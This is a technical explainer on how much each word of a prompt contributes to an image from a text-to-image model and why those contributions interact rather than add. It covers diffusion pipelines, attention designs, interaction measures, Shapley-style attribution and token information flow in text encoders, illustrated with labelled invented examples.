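# How much each word of a prompt contributes to a generated image, and why the contributions do not simply add up

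## How a text prompt steers an image generator

A text-to-image model is a neural network, or a chain of several, that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Most of the well-known open models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) established the design that Stable Diffusion later made popular, in which the network removes noise from a compressed version of the image and the words enter through attention layers. Developers have since replaced nearly every component but kept the overall design.

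People who use image generators often want to know how much one word contributed to a picture. The network is non-linear, so the effect of the word "hat" depends on the words around it, and the separate contributions may not add up to the effect of the whole prompt. Measuring them requires knowing how words affect the image and deciding what counts as a contribution.

### From prompt to picture

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.0 the prompt "monkey with hat walking". A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. All four words here are common and would normally become one token each, while a rare surname may become three or four. Punctuation can also affect how text is split. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model whose tokeniser splits anything inside quotation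 marks into single characters, because the user wants them to appear as lettering in the image.

The text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors, one per token. Each vector also reflects the other tokens, so the vector for "hat" in this prompt differs from the vector for "hat" alone. Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses a CLIP-type encoder, trained to match captions with images. Most newer systems use an existing language model. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 take their token vectors from Google's T5, according to *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025). LongCat-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026), and FLUX.2 uses a Mistral model (Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*).

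The encoder may also receive words that the user never wrote. FLUX.2 has an optional setting that "upsamples" the prompt by having a language model rewrite it before generation. Hugging Face gives the recommended temperature as 0.15, which makes the rewriting slightly random. A language model also expanded a short input for one demonstration of Qwen-Image-2.0, a travel poster, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy*. Anyone who wants to know what "hat" did in such a system has to decide whether the rewriter is part of the system. It is simpler to switch the rewriter off and study the text that the encoder receives.

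The next stage, the denoising loop, works on a latent, a small array of numbers that stands for the image. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, compression shrinks each side of the image by a factor f, so with f = 8 a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells. In training, the developers mix the latent x of a real image with random noise ε to get a noisy latent z, then give the network z, the noise level and the token vectors c of the caption. The network returns a noise prediction ε_θ(z, c), and training reduces its squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(z, c)‖². Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent, and a sampling rule removes some of it to produce the latent for the next step. Tang and colleagues used 30 steps.

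The random starting noise is the seed. With a different seed, the same prompt gives a different picture, in which the monkey and the hat look different or the hat may be missing. Some sampling rules also add a little fresh noise at every step, and with those rules, fixing the seed must also mean fixing the added noise.

Many current models predict something other than noise, but their output can be converted into a noise prediction. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, trained the network on straight paths from image x to noise ε, z = (1 − t)x + tε, with t running from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity along the path, v = ε − x. Combining the two equations gives ε = z + (1 − t)v, so the predicted velocity and the current latent z give the noise prediction.

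At each step most systems call the network twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method. During training they replaced the condition, at random and with a fixed probability, by a null token ∅, so that a single network learned both predictions. Their conditions were class labels such as dog breeds. In text-to-image models the prompt takes the place of the label, and an empty prompt usually serves as ∅. During generation they combined the two predictions:

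$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)$$

Here w is the guidance strength, and w = 0 leaves the prompted prediction unchanged. *A Priori Sampling of Transition States with Guided Diffusion* (2026) uses the other common form, which starts from the unprompted prediction and adds γ times the difference between the two predictions. The two forms are equivalent, with γ = 1 + w, so a reader comparing settings across papers needs to check which number each one reports. Suppose that for one cell of the latent the prompted prediction is 0.30 and the unprompted one is 0.20. With w = 6.5, the guided value is 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20 = 0.95. Guidance has increased the difference from the unprompted prediction from 0.10 to 0.75.

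This should help because, if both predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of log p(c | z). Removing the guided noise would then push the latent towards images that the prompt is more likely to describe. Ho and Salimans caution that this is not guaranteed with real networks, because in general no classifier has a gradient equal to the difference between the two predictions. They also found that stronger guidance makes the images less varied, so any experiment on prompt words should report the value of w.

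The prediction without the prompt can be computed in more than one way. *No Training, No Problem*, a 2024 paper on guidance, argues that a model that never learned a null token can still make this prediction if it is given a condition unrelated to the current image. Its tests slightly favored a randomly chosen real condition over a vector of random numbers, because the real condition is closer to what the model was trained on. The same problem of choosing a substitute comes up below, when only one word is removed.

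After the last step, a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. A few models work differently. Photoroom's PRXPixel denoises the pixels directly and needs no decoder, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. Autoregressive models have no denoising loop and produce an image as a sequence of visual tokens, predicting each from the earlier ones. Nvidia opened the weights of one such model, Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, on 25 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). Most research on how prompt words contribute to an image concerns diffusion models.

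### How image positions read the words

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and in SDXL is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. At several of these scales it has cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues define them as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the queries Q come from the image positions, and the keys K and values V come from the token vectors. For each image position the layer compares its query with the key of every token. The softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. A position where the monkey's head is forming might give a weight of 0.5 to "hat", 0.3 to "monkey" and the rest to the other tokens. Information flows one way only. The image positions change from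 layer to layer and from step to step, while the text encoder's output stays the same throughout, and each layer merely applies its own fixed projections to it.

Esser and colleagues called this use of a fixed text representation "not ideal" and replaced it with joint attention. Their network is a transformer that does not shrink and enlarge the image representation as the U-Net does. It divides the latent into patches of 2 by 2 cells, which gives 4,096 image positions for the 128 by 128 grid, and joins them with the token vectors in one sequence. Text and image have separate weights but share the attention operation, so every element of the sequence can attend to every other. *Seg4Diff* (2025) sorts this attention into four kinds: image positions attend to the image or to the text, and text tokens attend to the image or to one another. Each layer updates both the text and image vectors,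 so by the middle of the network the vector at the position of "hat" contains information from the noisy image at the current step.

Sources disagree on how far joint attention departs from one-way cross-attention. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) says that the two designs differ fundamentally. Another textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), counts FLUX.1 among the scaled-up versions of the same basic design, and *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) treats the part of joint attention in which image positions attend to text as equivalent to a U-Net's cross-attention. That equivalence is reasonable within one layer, but it fails across layers when measuring each word's contribution, because earlier layers have already changed the text encoder's vector for "hat" by the time a deep layer uses it.

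Words can also influence the image without attention over tokens. Stable Diffusion 3 condenses the whole prompt into one additional vector and uses it, together with the noise level, to scale and shift the activations in every layer. FLUX.1 does something similar with a CLIP vector. The LongCat-Image developers dropped this method after seeing negligible gains. In models that use it, attention weights don't measure the influence a word can have through the vector.

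Joint attention is the norm among the open models of 2025 and 2026. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes it, as do the documents on LongCat-Image and FLUX.2 and the report on Qwen-Image-2.0. Like FLUX.1, LongCat-Image keeps separate weights for text and image in roughly the first third of its blocks and uses a single shared stream afterwards. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, place Z-Image in the same family. Cross-attention remains mainly in the older Stable Diffusion models, which matter here because many attribution methods were built on them. BAGEL, the model in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), differs from both designs. It puts text and image tokens into one language model, where a text token can attend only to what precedes it, so when the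 prompt comes first, the image tokens can attend to the prompt but not the reverse.

### What counts as a contribution

Let N be the set of tokens in the prompt and S any part of it. The value function v(S) is a number measured on the images that the model generates when only the tokens in S are present. Write G(S, s) for the image that comes from seed s when a baseline, some stand-in for absence, takes the place of every token outside S, and write m for the measurement. Then

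$$v(S) = m(G(S,s)) \quad \text{or} \quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_s\,[\,m(G(S,s))\,]$$

depending on whether one fixes the seed or averages over seeds. Four words give 16 possible sets S. The formula looks complete, but it has no content until somebody has chosen the measurement, the baseline, the treatment of the seed and the units that make up N.

A crude measurement is the pixel distance between the new image and the original, which registers every change, including a monkey that has moved slightly to the left. A similarity score ignores such shifts. It uses a separate network, such as CLIP, to rate how well the image matches a text, so it misses whatever that network fails to recognize. A detector or human raters can also estimate the probability that an attribute appears. The last common option is the log-likelihood of an existing image x, v(S) = log p(x | S), which does not depend on any single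 seed because p describes the images from all seeds together.

Deleting "hat" from "monkey with hat walking" to create a baseline leaves "monkey with walking", a caption hardly anyone would write. The model's response to the broken grammar then gets mixed up with its response to the missing hat. Using a padding vector instead keeps the other tokens in their places. A neutral word such as "something" keeps the sentence intact but adds a meaning of its own. The stage at which the replacement happens also matters, because if the vector for "hat" is swapped after the text encoder has run, the vectors of the other words may still carry traces of it. The baseline for removing every token is usually the empty prompt.

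A word's average effect in a prompt, measured over many seeds, can differ from its effect on one image, measured with the seed fixed. In an invented example, a detector finds a hat in 90 of 100 images from the full prompt and in 5 of 100 after "hat" is deleted. Averaged over seeds, the word raises the probability of a hat by 0.85. But if one of the 5 seeds that produce a hat without the word also produces one with the full prompt, the word made no difference to whether that image contains a hat.

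Changing how contribution is measured can change how the words rank. With the detector and many seeds, "with" would probably score near zero, since a monkey and a hat in the same prompt tend to end up together anyway. With a fixed seed and pixel distance, it might score nearly as high as "hat", because deleting a preposition is a perturbation, and Tang and colleagues reported from pilot experiments that even minor perturbations gave significantly different images. The pixel result is useful for finding out which words the picture is sensitive to, but it is mostly noise for finding out where the hat came from.

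Contributions can be measured for tokens, words or concepts. The encoder receives tokens, but few people care about the contribution of the second fragment of a surname. Words are a more natural unit, but people are often interested in concepts, meaning one or more tokens that name one thing, attribute or style. For example, "Van Gogh" and "vanGogh" are different strings with different tokens, but *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) groups both under one artist. Grouping tokens also changes the calculation, because each group gets a single score that includes any interactions among its tokens instead of showing them separately.

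All of this assumes that the trained model stays fixed while the prompt varies. Lu and colleagues instead study training-data attribution, which varies the training data to estimate how much each contributor's images matter to the model.

People ask how much each word of a prompt contributes for different reasons, and they need different measurements. A user who asks for a monkey in a hat and keeps getting one without a hat has one prompt and perhaps one seed, and wants to know which word to change. An auditor who suspects that "nurse" shifts the apparent gender of the people in the pictures needs a probability over many seeds and a fair baseline, such as "person". Those who want to credit or pay artists named in prompts need to treat the concept as the unit and have some measure of style, and they must also split the credit when a prompt names two artists.

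## When contributions add up and when they do not

Once somebody has settled on a measurement, a baseline and a set of tokens, whether the contributions add up has an exact answer. The value function is additive if every token i has one fixed amount a_i such that

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N$$

where v(∅) is the value with no tokens present. The condition covers every subset, so "hat" has to be worth the same alone, beside "monkey" and in the full prompt. Game theorists study the same functions with players in place of tokens, and *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) uses their term for the additive case with v(∅) = 0, an "inessential" game.

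The two simplest experiments are adding a word to an empty prompt and deleting it from the full prompt. If v were additive, the gain from adding the word would equal the loss from deleting it. Two pairs of words, with all figures invented, show how far apart the gain and loss can be.

### Two pairs of words

Suppose a detector looks for a baseball bat in images from many seeds. It never finds one with an empty prompt. It finds one in 20% of the images for "baseball", 30% for "bat" and 95% for the two words together. The separate effects, 0.20 and 0.30, sum to 0.50, which is well short of 0.95. The leave-one-out effects are 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 for "baseball" and 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 for "bat". They sum to 1.40, which is more than there was to lose. The interaction is

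$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{baseball}) - v(\text{bat}) + v(\varnothing) = 0.95 - 0.20 - 0.30 + 0 = +0.45$$

Each leave-one-out effect equals the word's separate effect plus I, so one sum is 0.45 below the total and the other is 0.45 above it. Medical statisticians use the same formula for trials of two treatments, with response rates in place of v, as in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*.

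If the detector now looks for a bed, the empty prompt scores 0, "bed" 0.90, "mattress" 0.80 and both together 0.92. The separate effects sum to 1.70, so the interaction is 0.92 − 0.90 − 0.80 = −0.78. Removing "bed" from the pair lowers the score by only 0.12, and removing "mattress" lowers it by only 0.02. Someone who only removed one word at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although removing both makes the bed disappear.

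The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. "Bed" and "mattress" both make a bed more likely, yet their interaction is negative. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives the opposite example, from a model that scores the sentiment of text. "Bad" and "awful" both express negative sentiment, but their interaction is positive, so a method that reports the interaction as the pair's contribution makes the pair appear to express positive sentiment.

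Perhaps a better choice of amounts would rescue additivity. The natural attempt is a least-squares fit that gives all four combinations equal weight. In this fit each word's amount is the average of its separate and leave-one-out effects, (0.20 + 0.65)/2 = 0.425 for "baseball" and (0.30 + 0.75)/2 = 0.525 for "bat". (For two tokens these are also the Shapley values.)

| Tokens present | v(S) | Best additive fit | Error |
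|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.1125 | +0.1125 |
| "baseball" | 0.20 | 0.3125 | −0.1125 |
| "bat" | 0.30 | 0.4125 | −0.1125 |
| both | 0.95 | 0.8375 | +0.1125 |

Each error is a quarter of the interaction. An additive function has zero interaction, so the four errors, combined with the same plus and minus signs, must total 0.45, and least squares spreads that total evenly. No other additive formula has a smaller worst error, because four errors that combine to 0.45 cannot all be below 0.1125 in size. The fit also gives the empty prompt a negative probability. For "bed" and "mattress", the additive fit misses each value by 0.195 and predicts a probability of 1.115 for a bed when both words are present.

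In Tsang and colleagues' geometric version of the same test, the four values are heights above the corners of a rectangle, and the two inputs are additive exactly when a flat plane passes through all four points. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) warn that researchers often look for an interaction in the raw averages, but the interaction consists only of the residuals left after the separate effects are removed. The 0.95 for "baseball bat" therefore does not by itself measure how the words interact.

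### More than two tokens

With more tokens there can be interactions among three or more at once. A standard expansion keeps track of them all by giving every subset B of the tokens its own term:

$$\theta_B = \sum_{A \subseteq B} (-1)^{|B|-|A|}\, v(A), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{B \subseteq S} \theta_B$$

The terms are called Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi, and the operation that produces them is the Möbius transform. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, work it through for two elements. The empty set gets v(∅), each single element gets its separate effect, and the pair gets the interaction I defined above. For three tokens the last term is

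$$\theta_{123} = v(123) - v(12) - v(13) - v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) - v(\varnothing)$$

which is the interaction of tokens 1 and 2 when token 3 is present, minus their interaction when it is absent. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists this recursive rule among the properties of the dividends.

Any value function can be written this way, and *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes that only the dividends make the second formula hold for every S. Additivity means that every dividend for a set of two or more tokens is zero. The same paper calls v "d-additive" when the dividends are zero for all sets of more than d tokens, so an ordinary additive function is 1-additive and a function with no interactions beyond pairwise ones is 2-additive.

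A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ dividends. The 16 for "monkey with hat walking" are one constant, four for single words, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four words together. Ten words give 1,024 dividends, and twenty give 1,048,576. An additive function of twenty words needs 21 numbers, and a 2-additive one needs 211.

Measuring every interaction in a ten-word prompt requires 102,400 images, at 100 images for each subset of the words. A detection rate near 0.5, estimated from 100 images, has a standard error of about 0.05. If the estimates are independent, the standard error rises to about 0.10 for an interaction between two words, which combines four estimates, and to about 0.20 for one among four words, which combines sixteen. Many of the higher-order interactions in a real prompt would be smaller than 0.20.

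*Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* describes a dividend as the part of v that the members of B create jointly and that no smaller group creates. This description fits when the value rises only once all the words are present, because the only nonzero dividend then belongs to the whole set. It fits synonyms poorly. If any one of three words is enough to produce a bed with certainty, each single word has a dividend of +1, each pair −1, and the triple +1, for a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The triple's +1 corrects for the pairs subtracting too much, even though the three words together create nothing that two of them could not.

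### Where interactions come from

The simplest reason that contributions do not add up is saturation. "Bed" alone reaches 0.90, so "mattress" can add at most 0.10. Much of the resulting interaction comes from measuring the effects as probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 1, so when the separate effects are 0.90 and 0.80, the interaction must be −0.70 or lower, whatever the model does. Even if the two words were independent causes, each with its own chance of producing the bed, the chance with both would be 1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.98, and the interaction would be −0.72. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a psychology article, lists floor and ceiling effects on bounded scales among the reasons that interactions appear or disappear.

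Disambiguation usually works in the other direction. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and a second word can settle which. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, compared "a photo of a bat" with "a photo of a bat and a ball" in Stable Diffusion. Adding "and a ball" removed the animal from the image, and the heat map for "bat" then highlighted a stick-like object. Part of the effect of "ball" was therefore to change the effect of "bat". The sign of the interaction depends on what is being detected, so a detector of flying mammals would record the same change as a loss.

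White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, traced the ambiguity to the text encoder. They found that CLIP represents an ambiguous word as a mixture of its senses, and that removing one sense from the vector could make Stable Diffusion draw the other. Both senses rarely appear in the same image. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, generated 50 images for each of 171 ambiguous words with each of 11 models, and human raters judged about 95% of the images free of this doubling. So the 0.30 for "bat" in the example is best read as the share of seeds that lead to sports equipment. The other seeds may not all give the animal, since Kaskov and colleagues report that "bat" often produced Batman. In a test with one model, PixArt-α, using a language model to expand the single word into a fuller prompt reduced the doubling, as one would expect if context selects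 the sense.

Competition is the most troublesome of the three sources for prompt writers, because an added word can remove something the original prompt produced reliably. Du and colleagues replaced "peak" with "peafowl" in a prompt for a mountain, and the mountain vanished. They then encoded a mountain prompt and a peafowl prompt separately and gave the model both sets of vectors side by side, and almost nothing of the mountain remained. In that one case, the text encoder cannot have caused the loss by mixing the words. Their explanation is that some subjects take shape in fewer denoising steps than others, and the faster one determines the outline of the image.

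Jeong and Lee (2025) studied the problem more systematically in *Dominant vs. Dominated*. Their lead example is "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for which Stable Diffusion keeps drawing the castle and rarely draws the coaster. They used a vision-language model to answer five yes-or-no questions about each concept in an image. The score is 100 × C₁(5 − C₂)/25, where C₁ is the number of yes answers for the dominant concept and C₂ is the number for the other. They selected 300 prompts for which at least seven of ten images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored above 36. On the same prompts, 85% exceeded that threshold in SDXL and 67% in PixArt. Because the prompts were chosen for this failure, the figures show that it carries over between models, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

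Jeong and Lee ran a second experiment to find the cause. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to learn new concepts from sets of 120 images, varying how alike the images in each set were, then paired each concept with others in both word orders. The more alike the training images were, the more the learned concept tended to crowd out the other one. How much "coaster" contributes therefore depends partly on how alike the castle photographs in the training data were, which the prompt does not show. Newer architectures still omit concepts, which *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) calls a persistent problem.

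Competition and saturation both give negative interactions that can be the same size, so one has to look at all four values to tell them apart. If "coaster" alone yielded a coaster in 90% of images, the castle's name alone in none, and the two together in 10%, the interaction would be 0.10 − 0.90 − 0 = −0.80, almost the same as for "bed" and "mattress". But adding "mattress" to "bed" raised the score slightly, while adding the castle's name to "coaster" would cut it from 0.90 to 0.10.

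### When the effects do add up

The contributions of separate groups of tokens add up if the measurement is a sum of parts that have no tokens in common. Tsang and colleagues use the function y = x₁x₂ + x₃, where x₁ and x₂ interact but x₃ contributes independently of them. They propose as an axiom that an attribution method should follow such a split, here by assigning the value of x₁x₂ to the pair and the value of x₃ to the third input.

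Word contributions to an image add up only if both the model and the measurement allow it. Suppose "hat" produces a hat in 90% of images, "lighthouse" produces a lighthouse in 80%, and neither word affects the other's object. The expected number of these objects in an image is 0.90 with "hat" alone, 0.80 with "lighthouse" alone, and 1.70 with both words, so the contributions add up. They don't add up if the same images are scored by the chance that both objects appear. That chance is 0 with either word alone and, if the two objects appear independently, 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 with both words, so the entire 0.72 is due to interaction.

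Effects also add up, approximately, when the changes are small enough. This applies to changes that can be made by degrees, such as moving a token's vector a short way in some direction. Let f be a smooth measurement that depends on the vectors c, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be changes to two of them. A Taylor expansion gives

$$f(c+\delta_1+\delta_2) - f(c+\delta_1) - f(c+\delta_2) + f(c) \approx \delta_1^{T} H\, \delta_2$$

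where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Each separate effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the change, and the interaction shrinks with its square. At a tenth of the original size, the separate effects are about a tenth as large and the interaction about a hundredth. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves the general version, in which the dividend of a set equals the sum of the Taylor terms that involve all of its variables and no others. A triple's dividend therefore starts only with third-order terms and fades faster still.

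Deleting a word is a large enough change that a linear approximation can be poor. White and Cotterell ran an experiment that shows this, although that was not its purpose. They averaged the encodings of two one-word prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", each of which had always produced only its own object. If the chance of an object depended linearly on the encoding, each object would appear in half of the images. Instead, the first appeared in 77% and the second in 62%, with both present in 41.5%. They had also chosen only pairs for which averaging worked, which excluded pairs like "cat" and "dog" that gave a hybrid animal.

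### Interaction depends on the scale

In another invented prompt, an attribute appears in 10% of images with neither of two words, 20% with only the first, 30% with only the second and 60% with both. On the probability scale, the interaction is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = +0.20. In terms of ratios, there is no interaction, because the first word doubles the chance and the second triples it, whether or not the other is present. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so log v is exactly additive. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* also defines the interaction for odds, p/(1 − p), as a ratio that equals 1 when there is no interaction. Here the ratio is 1.56, so the interaction is positive again.

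The claim that two words do not interact is therefore incomplete unless it names a scale. If both words affect the image, they will interact on at least one scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, an epidemiological guide, if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

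Psychologists have argued about this for decades. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus, which explained that a suitable change of scale can remove any interaction without a crossover, meaning that neither factor's effect reverses direction when the other changes. Both word pairs above meet this condition. In each, the empty prompt scores lowest, followed by one word, then the other, then the two together. A rescaling could map these four scores to 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are additive because 1 + 2 = 3.

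Interactions are not only artefacts of measurement, because no single rescaling makes both pairs additive. If an increasing function g with g(0) = 0 did so, g(0.95) would equal g(0.20) + g(0.30) for "baseball" and "bat", and g(0.92) would equal g(0.80) + g(0.90) for "bed" and "mattress". The second sum is larger, so g(0.92) would exceed g(0.95), which is impossible for an increasing function. Using one scale for all prompts therefore leaves an interaction in at least one pair. For the invented castle and the coaster, no increasing function can remove the interaction even in that pair alone, because the castle's name changes nothing by itself but lowers the score when "coaster" is present.

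### How wrong a list of scores must be

A user may not mind that an explanation is inexact and simply want one number per word that predicts reasonably well. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, asked how large the error has to be. They were studying neural networks that make predictions by adding up one contribution per input feature, but their argument covers any fixed list of scores α₁, …, α_d for d features. In the notation used here, their insertion error for a subset S is

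$$\Big|\, v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \,\Big|$$

and the total error adds this up over all 2^d subsets. The deletion error does the same for what is lost when the features in S are removed from the full input. For two tokens the smallest possible total is simply the size of the interaction, 0.45 for "baseball" and "bat" and 0.78 for "bed" and "mattress".

The paper's main theorem concerns features that are either present or absent and fall into three groups of equal size, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The function is a sum of two products. It gains 1 when everything in S₁ and S₂ is present and another 1 when everything in S₂ and S₃ is present. The theorem gives a lower bound, computed by a linear program, on the total insertion error of any list of per-feature scores. With three features, the function is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ and the smallest possible total error is 2. A list that gives credit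 only to x₂ reaches this minimum, although x₂ alone adds nothing to the function. A companion theorem bounds the deletion error for a single product of all d features.

You et al. report that both bounds grow exponentially with the number of features, d. This is a conjecture based on curves fitted to numerical solutions for 2 to 20 features, and the theorems do not prove it. In the fitted curves, each added feature multiplies the deletion error by about 1.94 and the insertion error by about 1.22. The fitted constants are rough. For 18 features, the insertion curve gives a minimum total error of about 138, but an all-zero list of contributions has a total error of 128, so the true minimum is at most 128.

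These errors are also totals over all subsets, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The fitted deletion total for 20 features is about 185,000, or 0.18 per subset when averaged over 1,048,576 subsets, on a function that runs from 0 to 1. The average is about 0.23 at 10 features, so in this case it falls slightly as features are added. The insertion average falls much faster, because the function is zero on nearly every subset and a list of zeros has no error on those.

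The bound for deleting features also applies to adding synonyms to a prompt when any one of them is enough. In a single product, removing one or more features lowers the output by exactly 1, just as adding one or more of these synonyms raises it by exactly 1. With twenty such words, a best list gives each of them 0.10, so it predicts 0.10 for one word alone and 2 for all twenty, when the true value is 1 in both cases. Errors this large can occur in the cases people would actually try, even when the average error is only 0.18.

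Real prompts rarely match the theorems' assumptions. Few contain twenty synonyms, and detection rates are graded and seldom exact products. The total error also counts the word "with" by itself as heavily as the full prompt with one word missing. You et al. attribute the failure to correlated features, but the functions in the theorems have no data distribution, so their features cannot be correlated. The scores fail because these functions multiply features together. I would not use the bounds to estimate the error for a particular prompt, but they do show that a better method will not find per-word scores that fit every subset.

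Scores for groups of features can fit exactly. As a proof by You and colleagues shows, a polynomial made up of m products needs at most m groups to reach zero error, and their own model learns groups for this reason. This works well for "baseball bat", which needs only one extra score, for the pair. It works less well for synonyms. The rule "any of these three words is enough" is one short sentence, but written as products it has seven terms, the same seven dividends as before.

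### Scores that always sum to the total

Several popular methods, including Shapley values, guarantee that their scores sum exactly to v(N) − v(∅). This property, called completeness, does not show that the words' contributions add up, because any total can be divided into shares. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace completeness to cost-sharing problems in economics, where a group has to divide a bill so that the shares cover it. Passengers sharing a taxi can divide the fare this way even if the ride would have cost nearly as much for one person.

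Completeness requires only that the scores of all the words sum to their total effect, while additivity requires this for every subset of the words too. If the total effect of "baseball" and "bat" is 0.95, their scores could be 0.20 and 0.75, 0.65 and 0.30, or 0.475 and 0.475. All three pairs are complete, but they differ on which word matters more, so choosing between them requires a further assumption. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such assumptions and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

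A complete set of scores can still be useful, for instance for dividing a fixed sum of money among the artists named in a prompt. But the scores are misleading when read as predictions. Averaging the separate and leave-one-out effects gives "bed" 0.51 and "mattress" 0.41, which sum to 0.92 as they should. Yet "bed" alone produces a bed in 90% of images, not the roughly half that a user might predict from its score.

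## How tokens mix inside the text encoder and the image network

Measuring v for all four combinations of two words is enough to detect an interaction but does not show where in the model the two influences merged. They can merge in the text encoder or in the softmax of an attention layer, where tokens share a fixed total weight. They can also merge in joint attention, where the image alters the token vectors, and over the denoising steps, because each step starts from the previous step's output.

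### What one token's vector holds

A text encoder is a stack of attention layers in which the tokens exchange information. CLIP's encoder has a causal mask, so each token receives information only from the tokens before it. In "monkey with hat walking", the vector for "hat" can therefore reflect "monkey", but not the other way around. Gemma, the Google language model that the image model SANA uses as its encoder, has the same restriction. T5 has no such mask, so each of its vectors can reflect the whole prompt.

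In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested what information individual token vectors carry by generating images from them. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors of a few chosen tokens, and filled every other position with the vector the encoder produces for a padding-only sequence. They used 1,053 prompts with five seeds each, and a vision-language model judged whether the images showed a given lexical item (a word or fixed expression with a single meaning).

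Most of the results come from FLUX-schnell, a faster version of FLUX.1. In this model, 89% of lexical items had at least one token whose vector alone was enough to produce the item. For example, T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produces a pelican. Among items with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens could not produce the item by themselves. When all of these tokens were masked, about 99% of the prompts that had succeeded before still did. The overall success rate rose from 83.5% to 87.0%, a net gain of only 12 out of 339 prompts.

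To test whether items in a prompt influence each other, Kaplan and colleagues generated one image from an item's vectors encoded within the prompt and another from the item encoded alone. They counted an influence if a second item from the prompt appeared only in the first image. The vector for "pool" in "a pool by a table" produced a pool table, but the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" produced no green. They found an influence in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs (10.65%). The rate was higher for SANA, at 17.45%.

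These rates are rough, because the judging model agreed with human raters on only 81% of the cross-item cases that were checked. The test also misses any influence that changes an item without bringing in another one. For example, used alone, the vector for "runway" produces a fashion runway when the prompt mentions a businesswoman and an airport runway when it mentions a businessman. An auditor looking for gender effects would care about that change even if no person appears in either image.

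Context can also give an ambiguous word the wrong sense. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium", for which FLUX rendered the wrong sense although human raters found the prompts unambiguous. In 93% of cases, the ambiguous word's vectors from the full prompt already gave the wrong sense, while its vectors from a short phrase such as "bats fly" gave the right one. Putting the short phrase's vectors into the full prompt cut FLUX-schnell's error rate from 94% to 14%. In most of these prompts, then, context words such as "baseball" change what the ambiguous word contributes before denoising begins. Nano-Banana, a closed Google model, rendered the wrong sense for 26% of the same prompts, but the comparison favors it because the prompts were chosen from FLUX's failures.

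### End-of-text markers and padding

CLIP distributes information differently. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses a CLIP encoder, no single token could produce the item on its own for 55% of lexical items. CLIP puts an end-of-text marker after the last word, and the vector at that position carries much of the prompt's information. Kaplan and colleagues found that images generated from this vector alone matched the whole prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for images generated from all the vectors. The causal mask helps explain this, because the marker is the first position that can reflect every word.

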